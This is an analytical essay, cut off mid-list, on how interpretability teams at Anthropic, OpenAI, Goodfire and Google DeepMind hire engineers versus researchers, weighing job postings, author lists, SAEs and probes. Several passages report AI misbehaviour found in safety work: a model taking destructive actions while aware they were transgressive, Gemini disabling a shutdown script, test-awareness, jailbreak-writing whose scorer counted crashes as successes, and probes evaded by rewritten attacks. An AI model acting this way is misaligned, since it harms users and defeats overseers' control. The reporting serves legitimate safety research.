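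In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic still asked engineers to "implement and analyze" experiments, both on toy problems and on large models, but no longer asked them to design any. Three months later, it wanted engineers to build tools for researchers' experiments and no longer listed running experiments among the engineers' duties.

Anthropic's demand for research experience rose and then fell. In 2024 it asked for none, only a wish to learn more about the research. In January 2026 it wanted "some experience contributing to empirical AI research projects", but in April it told applicants they needed no research experience. The job had changed since 2024, when Anthropic sought engineers who would learn to do research. By April 2026 the role was to build infrastructure, and it was enough to be curious about what the infrastructure was for.

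The technical skills Anthropic wanted became more specific over the same three months. In January it asked for experience with "GPUs or Pytorch". In April it mentioned memory management, ways of splitting a model across chips, the speed of a running model, and the software for programming both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It also explained how the work resembled training and running a production language model, probably because it hoped to recruit people who did those jobs. In the same posting, Anthropic said that engineering had become a bottleneck for the research.

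Between January and April 2026, Anthropic dropped two sample projects from its research engineer posting and added one. The first dropped project was making experiments quick to launch and analyse, though the April duties still include tools that let researchers experiment rapidly. The second was an interactive display of attention between tokens, which helps a researcher look at one mechanism inside a model. The new project was a system that steers models at scale. Anthropic compared it to Golden Gate Claude, the public demonstration of the model with its bridge feature turned up, but said the new system would be for safety research. The change fits the team's turn towards work with a near-term safety use, as does a new duty to help with safety audits that have real deadlines. Garcon, the tool for reaching a model's internals, is a sample project in all three research engineer postings.

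None of these requirements is strict. Anthropic lists them under "You may be a good fit if you" and encourages people to apply even if they don't meet them all. An engineer with four years' experience and a good interpretability paper might well have been hired on any of these dates.

### The missing line about boundaries

In April 2024 Anthropic told applicants, "We do not have boundaries between engineering and research". It expected all its technical staff to contribute to both. The 2026 postings omit the line, but that does not necessarily mean the team stopped mixing the two.

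However, the line came from standard text about the whole company, which Anthropic also used that month in its scientist posting and in *Team Manager, Interpretability*. By January 2026 it had cut the line from the scientist posting too, even though it still expected scientists to write code. Someone in recruitment may have shortened the standard text without considering the interpretability team.

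The manager posting is better evidence of how that team worked in 2024, because it has a passage specifically about the team. Anthropic wrote that all three of the team's subteams needed a blend of engineering and research expertise. It also thought that leading research, engineering, project management and people management was too much for one person in a larger team, so it paired a manager with a technical lead, who kept both research and engineering.

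### An infrastructure post from 2024

Anthropic's *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Interpretability* posting, which survives as a job-board copy from about September 2024, lists the same four duties, word for word, as the research engineer posting of January 2026. It also lists the same five sample projects, but doesn't name Garcon. It required 5 to 10 or more years of software experience but did not require research experience.

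Anthropic appears to have reused the text of its infrastructure job posting for research engineers, adding a line about research experience. It had done so by July 2025, when a job board summarised the research engineer posting with those duties and the January 2026 salary range. The infrastructure post had closed by August 2025, according to another job site's copy of the advertisement.

So the January 2026 column of the table contains wording from 2024. By mid-2025, the research engineer's duties no longer included reverse engineering, possibly because Anthropic had merged two jobs under one title. If so, the team was already looking for infrastructure engineers with no research background about four months after it published the bridge feature, and that search did not begin in 2026.

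Anthropic's pay range for the 2024 infrastructure post went up to $625,000, slightly above the $600,000 maximum for a research scientist that April.

But in 2024, even the infrastructure engineers' duties included experiments. The April 2026 posting is the first of these postings for an engineer on the team whose duties include none. This change is smaller than the one between the first and third columns of the table, and it happened within three months.

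The August 2026 post goes further, with no "research" in the job title. Much of the work it describes is new to Anthropic's interpretability postings. Earlier engineers built pipelines for activations, but Anthropic didn't ask them to design the environment where colleagues may experiment on the weights of its most advanced models, or to ensure that researchers' use of data follows company policy. The new engineer works closely with researchers, learns the science on the job, and represents the team in dealings with Anthropic's security and platform departments.

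The top salary is $75,000 below the research engineer's, and the reason isn't clear from the posting. Pay at Anthropic depends partly on seniority, so the company may have expected a less senior hire. It may also pay less for infrastructure work that requires no knowledge of how models train.

### Scientists still write code

Anthropic changed its scientist posting much less. The January 2026 version keeps all four duties from 2024, including building infrastructure, and adds a fifth, creating and analysing features and circuits. Applicants still need a strong research record and some work on interpretability. Anthropic also kept the statement that everyone on the team both writes code and does research.

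That sentence fitted the engineers' duties in 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with the engineering posting of April 2026, in which Anthropic no longer lists research, such as designing or interpreting experiments, among the duties. Scientists are still expected to do engineering. In practice, an engineer with a good idea for an experiment can probably still run it, since the work is collaborative and the tools are available. The listed duties matter more when an engineer has time for only one of two tasks that week.

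In April 2024, the maximum salary Anthropic listed for scientists was $80,000 higher than for research engineers. By January 2026, the engineers' maximum had risen by $40,000, the scientists' had fallen by $40,000, and the two salary ranges were identical. This is modest evidence that Anthropic now values engineers more highly relative to scientists, but it could equally be that Anthropic decided to put all technical staff on one pay scale. The ranges also leave out equity, which Anthropic described in 2024 as a major part of its pay.

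There is no sign that engineers were replacing scientists. In its January 2026 posting *Research Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic said the team had no management vacancies but was "actively growing" in both research engineers and research scientists. The posting gave no numbers, so the balance between the two roles could have changed a lot or not at all.

### OpenAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind

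OpenAI's change of job title looks like a move in the opposite direction, towards researchers. The company advertised for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability* in June 2025 and was still using that title in September. By April 2026 it had changed the title to *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), according to a copy of the posting stored by a careers site.

The text under the title stayed the same. Both versions ask for a PhD or research experience, and for at least two years of research engineering. In both, the person hired develops a research plan, publishes the results and builds infrastructure for studying models at scale. OpenAI already had these academic requirements in 2025, so the new title does not mean that it raised them.

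OpenAI's interpretability team may just have adopted the title "Researcher" from the departments around it. The alignment and safety departments mostly use that title for their research posts. Of the 886 jobs OpenAI listed on 4 December 2026, at least 15 still combined research engineer and research scientist in one title. Seven of those were in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

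OpenAI raised the bottom of its pay range from $310,000 under the old title to $380,000 in a May 2026 copy of its *Researcher* post, and raised the top by $40,000. OpenAI expects one person to do both the research and much of the engineering, which is close to what Anthropic asked of its engineers and scientists in 2024.

Goodfire has advertised for infrastructure skills too. In November 2025, its *Research Engineer, Training Infrastructure* role was mainly about fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. Familiarity with interpretability tools was preferred but not required. The company's researchers might use the resulting models in their experiments, but an engineer could do most of this job at any AI company.

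Goodfire's job page from 4 December 2026 is much closer to the work of saving activations. The first project Goodfire suggests is a petabyte-scale system for storing activations during training and inference. Others include a search tool that uses a model's internals to find out when and why a behaviour emerged. Goodfire tells applicants that there is no typical day and that they will probably move between research engineering, infrastructure, the product and customer work. It requires "comfort working across research and engineering boundaries".

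Goodfire and Anthropic both want people who can manage petabytes of data, but only Anthropic has a separate job for it. Size is a likely reason. A company with about 40 employees can't easily employ an engineer who only schedules chips, while a company with thousands of chips and its own security department can employ several.

Google DeepMind, which formed an applied interpretability team in 2025, still includes research in its engineers' duties. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), posted in August, covers a whole department that works on the safety of very advanced AI. One of the four listed duties is to research interpretability techniques "to understand what AI systems are thinking". Applicants need three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and some experience working with research teams. Google DeepMind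 set the same minimum for the London version in July.

This posting is poor evidence about interpretability alone because it covers so many subjects, and a successful applicant might work entirely on a different part of safety. But it does show Google DeepMind describing engineers as people who do research four months after Anthropic had stopped doing so. Even if Anthropic's engineers have become more specialised, it isn't clear that engineers at the other large employers have.

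The table gives the details of the posts outside the earlier comparison. Salaries exclude equity.

| Post | Date of copy | Experience asked for | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research scientist | April 2024 | Strong research record; some interpretability work | $280,000–600,000 |
| Anthropic, ML infrastructure engineer | About September 2024 | 5–10+ years of software | $280,000–625,000 |
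| Anthropic, research scientist | January 2026 | Strong research record; some interpretability work | $315,000–560,000 |
| OpenAI, research engineer / scientist | 2025 | PhD or research experience; 2+ years of research engineering | $310,000–460,000 |
| OpenAI, researcher | May 2026 | PhD or research experience; 2+ years of research engineering | $380,000–500,000 |
| Goodfire, training infrastructure | November 2025 | 4+ years of machine-learning engineering, at least 2 of them on large models | $180,000–350,000 |
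| Goodfire, general engineering role | December 2026 | 4+ years in infrastructure, research engineering or distributed systems | $200,000–500,000 |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | August 2026 | 3 years in software or machine learning | $174,000–253,000, plus a 15% bonus target |

Google DeepMind's highest salary is lower than Anthropic's lowest. The companies hire at different levels and give different amounts of equity, so the figures are more useful for tracking one employer's pay over time than for ranking employers.

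### Which posts are still open

OpenAI and Goodfire were recruiting in early December 2026. OpenAI's opening is now called "Researcher, Alignment Interpretability" and is in its alignment department, whereas a job site had listed the older post under Safety Systems. OpenAI no longer lists either of the older titles.

The latest public listings for Anthropic's interpretability roles date from summer 2026. Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed a research engineer post and a research scientist post on 23 April. A job board still listed both on 21 July, and the infrastructure role was listed in August. It is unclear whether any of these three posts, or Google DeepMind's, is still open. Each interpretability title appears only once on Anthropic's April page, but one entry could cover one vacancy or several, so counting entries wouldn't show the balance between engineers and scientists.

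### Author lists as a second measure

Unlike its job postings, the author lists of Anthropic's papers name people who contributed to the work. Four papers cover most of the period. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer model by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), came first, in October 2023. It was followed by the Claude 3 Sonnet paper by Templeton and colleagues and the circuit-tracing paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). The most recent, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a July 2026 paper on the concepts that a model can put into words. Liang (2026) lists its authors in a set of slides with the same title.

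| Paper | Published | Authors | Marked as core or equal contributors | Authors also on the previous paper in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | October 2023 | 24 | 5 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | 26 | 2 | 12 |
| Circuit tracing | March 2025 | 27 | 8 | 18 |
| Global workspace | July 2026 | 16 | 3 | 7 |

Anthropic's author lists stayed at about 25 names while the research moved from a one-layer model to production models, and the latest list is the shortest. The lists should have grown if Anthropic had added a group of engineers to every project. The one-layer paper already had 24 authors, so although a few people could have run its experiments, it may be wrong to say that a few people could once do all of this work alone.

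The length of an author list is a poor guide to the size of the team, however. Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 positions in April 2024, and the paper it published the next month had 26 authors, so at least nine of them must have come from outside those positions. The drop to 16 authors in 2026 doesn't mean that the team shrank, either, since a larger team can divide its people among several papers.

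The names on the author lists also changed a lot. Nine of the 27 authors in 2025 were on neither of the two earlier lists, and nine of the 16 in 2026 were on none of the earlier three. Joshua Batson is the only person on all four. Some of the newcomers may be infrastructure engineers, but the lists don't include job titles, and people with the same title at Anthropic can do quite different work.

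The author contribution statements that Anthropic attaches to papers such as the first and third would be a better measure. Counting who got credit for infrastructure, tools, experiments and writing would show whether the same people still do several of these things or whether each now has its own specialists. It could also show whether engineers had stopped designing experiments before Anthropic removed that duty from the posting.

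Even that count would miss some engineers. Someone who builds a visual tool for one paper has a good claim to be an author, but an engineer who keeps petabytes of activations available to every project may not be listed on any paper, even though all of them depend on that work. The August 2026 job involves this kind of shared system, and author lists are likely to leave out more of Anthropic's engineering staff as it hires more people for such jobs.

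## The case for hiring specialist engineers

Supporters of hiring specialists think the large teams already know roughly what to do but are short of people who can do it on production models. Anthropic told applicants in April 2024 that superposition, the main obstacle to understanding language models, had turned from an open research question into "primarily an engineering challenge". It added that few things could speed up the work more than great infrastructure. Two years later, Anthropic wrote that engineering and infrastructure had become "a bottleneck". Goodfire takes a similar view. Its account of harvesting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking ends with a section headed "Engineering is core to interpretability".

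The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Methods that work on small models also work on large ones.
2. Getting them to work at that size takes skills that engineers already have from training and running production models.
3. Good shared tools speed up every researcher on the team.
4. Safety audits of new models have deadlines, so the systems behind them have to be reliable.

### Why engineers from outside the field could help

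SAEs are the best evidence that methods carry over from small models to large ones. Anthropic took them from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet in seven months, and Ryzhenkov and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, describe the later paper as scaling up the approach "with minimal algorithmic improvements". That slightly understates the redesign of the training penalty, but the main change was size. Goodfire has since trained an SAE on a trillion-parameter model and used its features to steer the model. Some problems, such as the share of dead features, got worse as the models grew.

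Anthropic matches parts of the work to jobs that AI companies already have. It compares training an SAE to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, because both have to run stably across thousands of chips. Steering needs a customised version of the software that serves a model to users. Anthropic says it wants people who find whatever is slowing the research down, fix it and move on, rather than trying to squeeze out the last 0.1% of performance.

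An engineer who has spent years keeping pretraining runs going has already seen many of these failures. The engineer would still have to learn what a feature is and what a good SAE looks like, but could probably do so faster than a scientist could learn distributed training. Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author on Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper, told Latent Space in 2025 that because interpretability is young, newcomers have far fewer concepts to learn than in a field like physics.

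Shared tools are worth more to a bigger team. Suppose a better tool saves each researcher two hours a week. A group of three would save six hours, which hardly justifies a new hire, but a group of 20 would save 40 hours, or one person's full working week. In August 2026 Anthropic described its new infrastructure engineer's task as making access to frontier models "low-friction for every researcher".

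Anthropic's research philosophy also supports hiring specialists. Anthropic believes the most valuable AI research will be "big science", and says it works as a single team on a few large efforts. Big science in other fields usually involves a division of labour. For example, most of the physicists who analyse collisions at a particle accelerator didn't build its magnets. A team with one enormous store of activations can keep a storage engineer busy for years, while 20 people with 20 small projects can't. But the philosophy doesn't require specialists. Anthropic described it in the same words in April 2024, and said in the same paragraph that it had no boundaries between engineering and research.

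Another argument for hiring specialist engineers is comparative advantage. A commenter on Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique of Anthropic's SAE research, argued that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments people wanted, but not the scaling experiment. If so, a large company should hire for the work that outsiders can't do and leave more of the rest to them.

Another reason to hire engineers is speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI is advancing so quickly that interpretability has to move fast to mature in time to matter. A company can hire ten good infrastructure engineers this year if it pays enough, but it can't buy a conceptual breakthrough on the same schedule.

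### How much faster projects could get

Calling infrastructure a bottleneck doesn't say how much a team would gain by improving it. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives a way to work this out. If a share $p$ of a project's time goes on infrastructure, and that part becomes $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up of the whole project} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a hypothetical project takes ten weeks, five for infrastructure and five for choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If new engineers do the infrastructure work five times faster, it takes one week and the whole project takes six, making the project 1.67 times faster. Even if the infrastructure took no time, the other five weeks would remain, so the project could not run more than twice as fast.

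The result depends heavily on $p$. If infrastructure took up 80% of the time, the same improvement would make projects 2.8 times faster, but at 20% it would make them only 1.2 times faster. Anthropic and Goodfire don't say what the share is on their teams.

The best next hire also changes as the infrastructure improves. In the ten-week project, the engineers saved four weeks. A scientist who halved the time spent on choosing and interpreting experiments would have saved two and a half weeks. Once the project is down to six weeks, further engineering can save at most one more week, while the scientist can still save two and a half. So if hiring engineers works, the bottleneck argument for hiring more of them should weaken.

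Amdahl's law probably understates the value of engineering in one respect, because it assumes that the team does the same project before and after a speedup, when faster systems also change what people try. With a harvest as quick as Goodfire's, a researcher who picks the wrong layer can find out the next morning and run the job again. If each attempt took a week, many researchers would settle for the first result.

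However, the invented example counts all infrastructure time as lost, even though researchers spend some of that time waiting for jobs and can work on something else while they wait.

### Safety audits

Audits provide some of the best recent evidence for hiring specialist engineers, because they turn interpretability research into something other people depend on. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it has run, with each major model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reports the company's first use of mechanistic interpretability tools in these tests.

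In February 2026, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles for Claude Opus 4.6. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware, as it acted, that the actions were transgressive. That awareness would be hard to detect from the model's behaviour alone.

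The work behind such a finding has to be redone for new models, because an SAE trained on one model's activations can't simply be reused on another's. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in an April 2026 system card, the team trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used, the SAE's features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The team trained the SAE on a snapshot from post-training, which comes late in development and leaves limited time to collect activations, train the SAE, label its features and investigate anything worrying before release.

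New models also come out often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, the card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic (2026) also gives September as the release date of Claude Sonnet 5.5. With gaps of 24 and 39 days between cards, cutting a harvest from a week to six hours removes a serious delay, although a team can prepare for several models at once and may not give each one a full interpretability audit.

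Reliability matters at least as much as speed. If a steering system silently does nothing, a scientist doing ordinary research may lose a few days, but during an audit the company might release a model partly because of the false result. Engineers who have run production systems tend to build in checks for this kind of failure, while someone writing code for a single paper can easily skip them.

Still, interpretability is a small part of these audits. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and its section on the model's internals takes up about four. Audits can also fall behind for reasons unrelated to infrastructure. If the team finds a feature labelled "guilt" active during a destructive action, for example, faster chips won't help much in deciding what that means.

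### What team members say about the work

Ameisen wrote a book on building machine-learning products, and later fine-tuned production models at Anthropic before moving to interpretability. In the conversation with Latent Space, Ameisen disagreed when a host suggested that research seemed a lot more valuable than engineering. Ameisen said that getting an experiment to run and interpreting it correctly is often harder than having the idea, and that this was "certainly" true of fine-tuning and true "to a certain extent" of interpretability.

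Trenton Bricken, a lead author on the one-layer paper, gave a similar account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. Bricken joined Anthropic's interpretability team when it had five people and plenty of ideas that nobody had properly carried out. The team needed careful experiments with quick feedback. Bricken said of this contribution, "It's not all engineering, but quite a lot of it has been". When code in another part of the system blocked an experiment, Bricken would often fix it, or at least patch it well enough to get a result.

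Both accounts suggest that good execution was scarce, but they are weaker evidence that people with no research background can provide it. Bricken had been a graduate student in computational neuroscience and worked on sparse coding, which is closely related to SAEs. When an experiment failed, Bricken would inspect the weights, ask what the network was learning and try something else. Ameisen was an experienced engineer, but thinks that research and engineering are "not separate skill sets".

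A better example of what a specialist could contribute comes from Tom Conerly, Adly Templeton and three colleagues, who described their improvements to SAE training in Anthropic's April 2024 notes. They wanted to lower the loss, and a change was generally worth making if it consistently cut the loss by at least 1%, or simplified the setup without raising the loss much. The new setup let them train SAEs with several million features without trouble.

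An engineer with little interest in what the features mean could do much of this work, because there is a number to improve and a quick way to measure progress. But Conerly and colleagues also wrote that they hadn't grappled with the fact that loss isn't what they ultimately care about. Somebody has to notice when a lower loss stops producing more useful features. On the specialist view, a scientist at the next desk can do that if the scientist and the engineer talk often enough.

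### Do teams that build large systems overrate engineering?

A team that has built large systems has reasons to say that engineering is the bottleneck. Anthropic made both of its statements in job postings, and Goodfire ends its account by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Companies naturally tell the engineers they want to hire that engineering matters. The team may also be biased without meaning to be, since a team full of good engineers may keep finding engineering problems because monitoring tools measure slow jobs but nothing reveals a missing concept.

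People at Anthropic have named other obstacles. In July 2024, Chris Olah, the interpretability team's research lead, listed hurdles beyond superposition. Joshua Batson, also on the team, gave a talk in August 2026 about moving interpretability from art towards science. In the abstract for *Interpretability* (Batson, 2026), he writes that the team has found many striking phenomena inside models but that "we lack a strong theory" of what gives rise to them. Better infrastructure would probably help the team find more phenomena, but it is much less clear that it would produce the theory.

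Having a motive to say something doesn't make it false, and theorists have a similar motive to say that the field lacks theory. Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about bottlenecks. Goodfire's engineering made its harvest many times faster, and Anthropic has put interpretability results in its system cards. Anthropic is also willing to pay high salaries to engineers without research experience, which suggests that it believes its own claim, though it could still be wrong.

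This reply works better for Anthropic's 2026 claim than for its 2024 claim. In 2024, Anthropic said that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem. SAEs then scaled to Claude 3 Sonnet, but they missed some of the concepts the model had learned, and nobody has shown that better engineering alone would close that gap. The 2026 claim is only that engineering is one bottleneck, which could be true even if the deepest problems are conceptual. A team could check this with fairly little effort by recording how many weeks people on each project spent building or waiting for systems and how many they spent working out what to try next.

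## The case for researchers who build their own systems

Supporters of the combined-role view think interpretability teams often can't tell building systems apart from deciding what to try next, and so can't record how many weeks they spend on each. For example, a researcher sees something odd, changes a few lines of code and runs the experiment again, and may not know until later whether the odd result was a bug or a discovery.

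Speed is one reason to give both jobs to the same person. Nanda and colleagues try to find out within two weeks whether a new research direction is working, and drop it if they see no signs of progress. If each result determines the next experiment, and changing and running the code takes an hour, a researcher who writes the code can do about 80 experiments in ten working days. If every change has to wait a day for an engineer, the researcher can do ten.

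Some mistakes are also hard to spot for anyone who knows only half of the system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes one from tests of Google's Gemini models. The team used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, to write better *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In early runs it sometimes made the jailbreak so long that the server crashed, and the scoring code counted the missing response as a success. An engineer who saw only the crashes, or a scientist who saw only the rising score, might not have connected the two.

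The third reason is that many useful methods need little infrastructure, so a specialist may not have enough work. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have tested this more thoroughly than most.

### Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team

In 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for someone to join its applied interpretability team, which would start with only the new hire and Arthur Conmy, who would run it day to day. The team was meant to make production models safer by using their internals. The company told applicants to expect to spend half their time on new research and half on implementing known methods, though this would vary a lot. The ideal candidate had machine-learning engineering experience and had done some interpretability research on language models.

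The team planned to try simple techniques first and compare them with strong baselines, such as changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. If a method that used the model's internals couldn't beat changing the prompt, the team would work on a different problem.

This policy is easier to follow when the same people do the research and the engineering. Someone hired to build an SAE pipeline has little reason to ask whether adding a sentence to the prompt would work as well, and may not be able to cancel the pipeline if the answer is yes. In a team of two, having a specialist engineer would also have left only one person to do the research.

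Google DeepMind warned applicants that they would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD, and that the work could be messy and frustrating, with some tedious engineering.

### How SAEs lost to a simpler method

The wider interpretability team had already applied this kind of test to its own work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful user intent from a model's activations. The team had already built Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs, so a lack of infrastructure wasn't the problem.

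The researchers compared dense probes, which use every number in the activation, with sparse probes, which use only one or a few SAE features, on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few features for concepts such as danger or violence should be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

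The probes had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen. Both the training data and the test included harmless requests that looked harmful. In training, some of these asked the model to count the words in a harmful text, while in the test they asked it to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms.

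The dense probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Dense probes trained on the SAEs' rebuilt activations also did worse than those trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

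An activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, so a dense probe on one layer needs 3,584 weights and a constant, while an SAE with 131,072 features needs about 940 million weights.

But SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then realised that the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks, so an engineer asked to train a classifier on those datasets could have met the specification and delivered something useless. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which helped the dense probes too.

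Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce better sparse probes, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. The objection is a good one, and in hindsight Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won. They said this result alone wouldn't have made them change direction. Other groups had found similar problems, and the few clear successes for SAEs were mostly in niche or contrived settings.

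Later work has mostly supported their doubts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs looked promising for spotting faults in datasets, but that simpler methods could do about as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

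Large-scale SAE engineering is hard to justify if a team already knows what it wants to detect and can collect examples. It is easier to justify when nobody knows what to look for, as in some safety audits. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a team with an SAE won a contest to find a goal that Anthropic researchers had hidden in a model. However, Marks has pointed out that searching the training data by meaning also worked well in that contest.

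Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority but didn't stop training SAEs. In December 2025, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presented SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs may be worth more to outside researchers, who can use them without paying to train them.

### The turn to simple methods

The pragmatic approach that Nanda and colleagues announced that month grew partly out of this experience. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE of a given sparsity rebuilt activations. They later thought this had taught them little, because they didn't know how much accuracy any real purpose would require. Conerly and colleagues had acknowledged a similar problem with the loss they worked to lower at Anthropic.

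The team now wants projects to have a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that stands in for a safety problem expected in future ones. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. They develop more complicated methods only if these fail.

In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

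Anthropic used a nearly as simple method to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. The best direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

These examples slightly understate what specialists contribute. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as simple depends on the tools a team already has. For example, they say that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for a team that can easily produce them. An engineer may have spent months making them easy to produce.

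Nanda also argues that interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because it needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. A beginner can collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, subtract the average activations for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones, and use the difference to make a model's answers more cheerful. This works on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that runs on a laptop. Nanda advises beginners to learn how to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but not to bother training one.

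Research that matters for the newest models is harder to do. Nanda and colleagues no longer consider GPT-2 Small reliably useful to study, because it is so far from the frontier that its quirks may not carry over to newer models. They think simple techniques especially help people outside the large companies, since these techniques tend to need less computing power and infrastructure. But putting even a simple technique into a production model requires access to that model and to the software that runs it.

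### Putting probes into Gemini

The best objection to the combined-role view comes from Google DeepMind's own experience. Before the applied team hired anyone, Conmy worked on a project to use model internals against violations of Gemini's safety policies. According to Google DeepMind, this meant solving "a bunch of gnarly infrastructure issues" in highly optimised inference code. If even a probe needs this much engineering, perhaps the company should have hired an engineer who specialised in such code.

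The work that followed shows what each kind of person could add. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to read each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But the usual designs failed on very long prompts. A standard linear probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

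$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the activation for token $j$, $\mathbf{w}$ is the probe's learned direction and $n$ is the number of tokens. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a million-token prompt, its tokens get only a ten-thousandth of the weight in the average. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. A probe that learned to give some tokens more weight missed 88%.

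The team trained the second probe on long prompts as well, which cut the misses to about 1%. But the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The team had to write its own data-loading system, which made the chips about five times more productive.

The team also found a research solution, a probe that computed a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and kept the highest, instead of averaging over the whole prompt. A short harmful request could then stand out however much harmless text surrounded it. Although the researchers trained this probe only on short prompts, it missed just 3% of the long-prompt attacks. But it raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the linear probe.

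A change to the formula had made most of the expensive engineering unnecessary. Someone told to speed up training on long prompts might have done that well without asking whether it was needed. János Kramár, who first found that similar probes could cope with long prompts, also built what the paper calls "foundational infrastructure that made all this work possible". This is a strong example in favor of combining the research and engineering roles.

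However, the seven authors had help putting the probes into production. They thank a separate Google group, Gemini Introspection, for adding probes to the deployed models, and name 15 people who worked on it. They don't report how much time each person spent, but the production work clearly took more than a few researchers who were good at coding.

The probes still have serious weaknesses. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the team's chosen probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda had warned that people would be too impressed by the near-perfect 2025 result, since nobody had yet had much chance to attack the probes. Fixing these weaknesses will probably take new research as well as better infrastructure.

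Google DeepMind's team has kept working with other groups. Six of the seven authors also appear on a June 2026 paper that Engels announced, which came from another collaboration.

The trouble with Gemini's inference code is therefore a reason to hire both kinds of people, but not necessarily into the same team. An interpretability team needs at least one researcher who understands the production system well enough to see which engineering problems a different method would avoid. It can borrow specialists from the product side when a method is ready for users, as Google DeepMind did. Borrowing them is harder for systems that only interpretability researchers need, such as a store of petabytes of activations, because a product team has little reason to build or maintain them.

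Borrowing also makes sense because some of the work only needs to be done once. Google DeepMind said that later projects could easily reuse what Conmy had built, with much less work. It also didn't expect the new hire to master all of it. Conmy offered to handle the messiest parts, and other engineers in the safety department would help.

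## The case for solving conceptual problems first

A team can get more out of its existing methods by hiring specialist engineers or researchers who write their own code. On the concepts-first view, doing so is premature because researchers don't yet know which units to divide a model into. A larger SAE gives them more features but doesn't settle whether the model computes with anything like those features.

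### Five hurdles at Anthropic

This worry also exists inside the teams that have scaled up the most. In July 2024, three months after Anthropic told applicants that superposition was mainly an engineering problem, Chris Olah agreed that researchers had made great progress on it, and asked in Anthropic's research notes what else stood between them and a mechanistic understanding of a model. Olah named five hurdles:

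1. *Missing features.* SAEs find only some of the features that a model has.
2. *Cross-layer superposition.* Several layers may share the work of representing one feature, so an SAE trained on a single layer picks up only part of it.
3. *Attention superposition.* A transformer's attention consists of parallel units called heads, and several heads may carry out one operation between them, much as several neurons share one feature.
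4. *Interference weights.* Features that overlap slightly also affect each other slightly. The weights therefore contain connections between unrelated things, such as bridges and tax forms, that are only a side effect of the packing.
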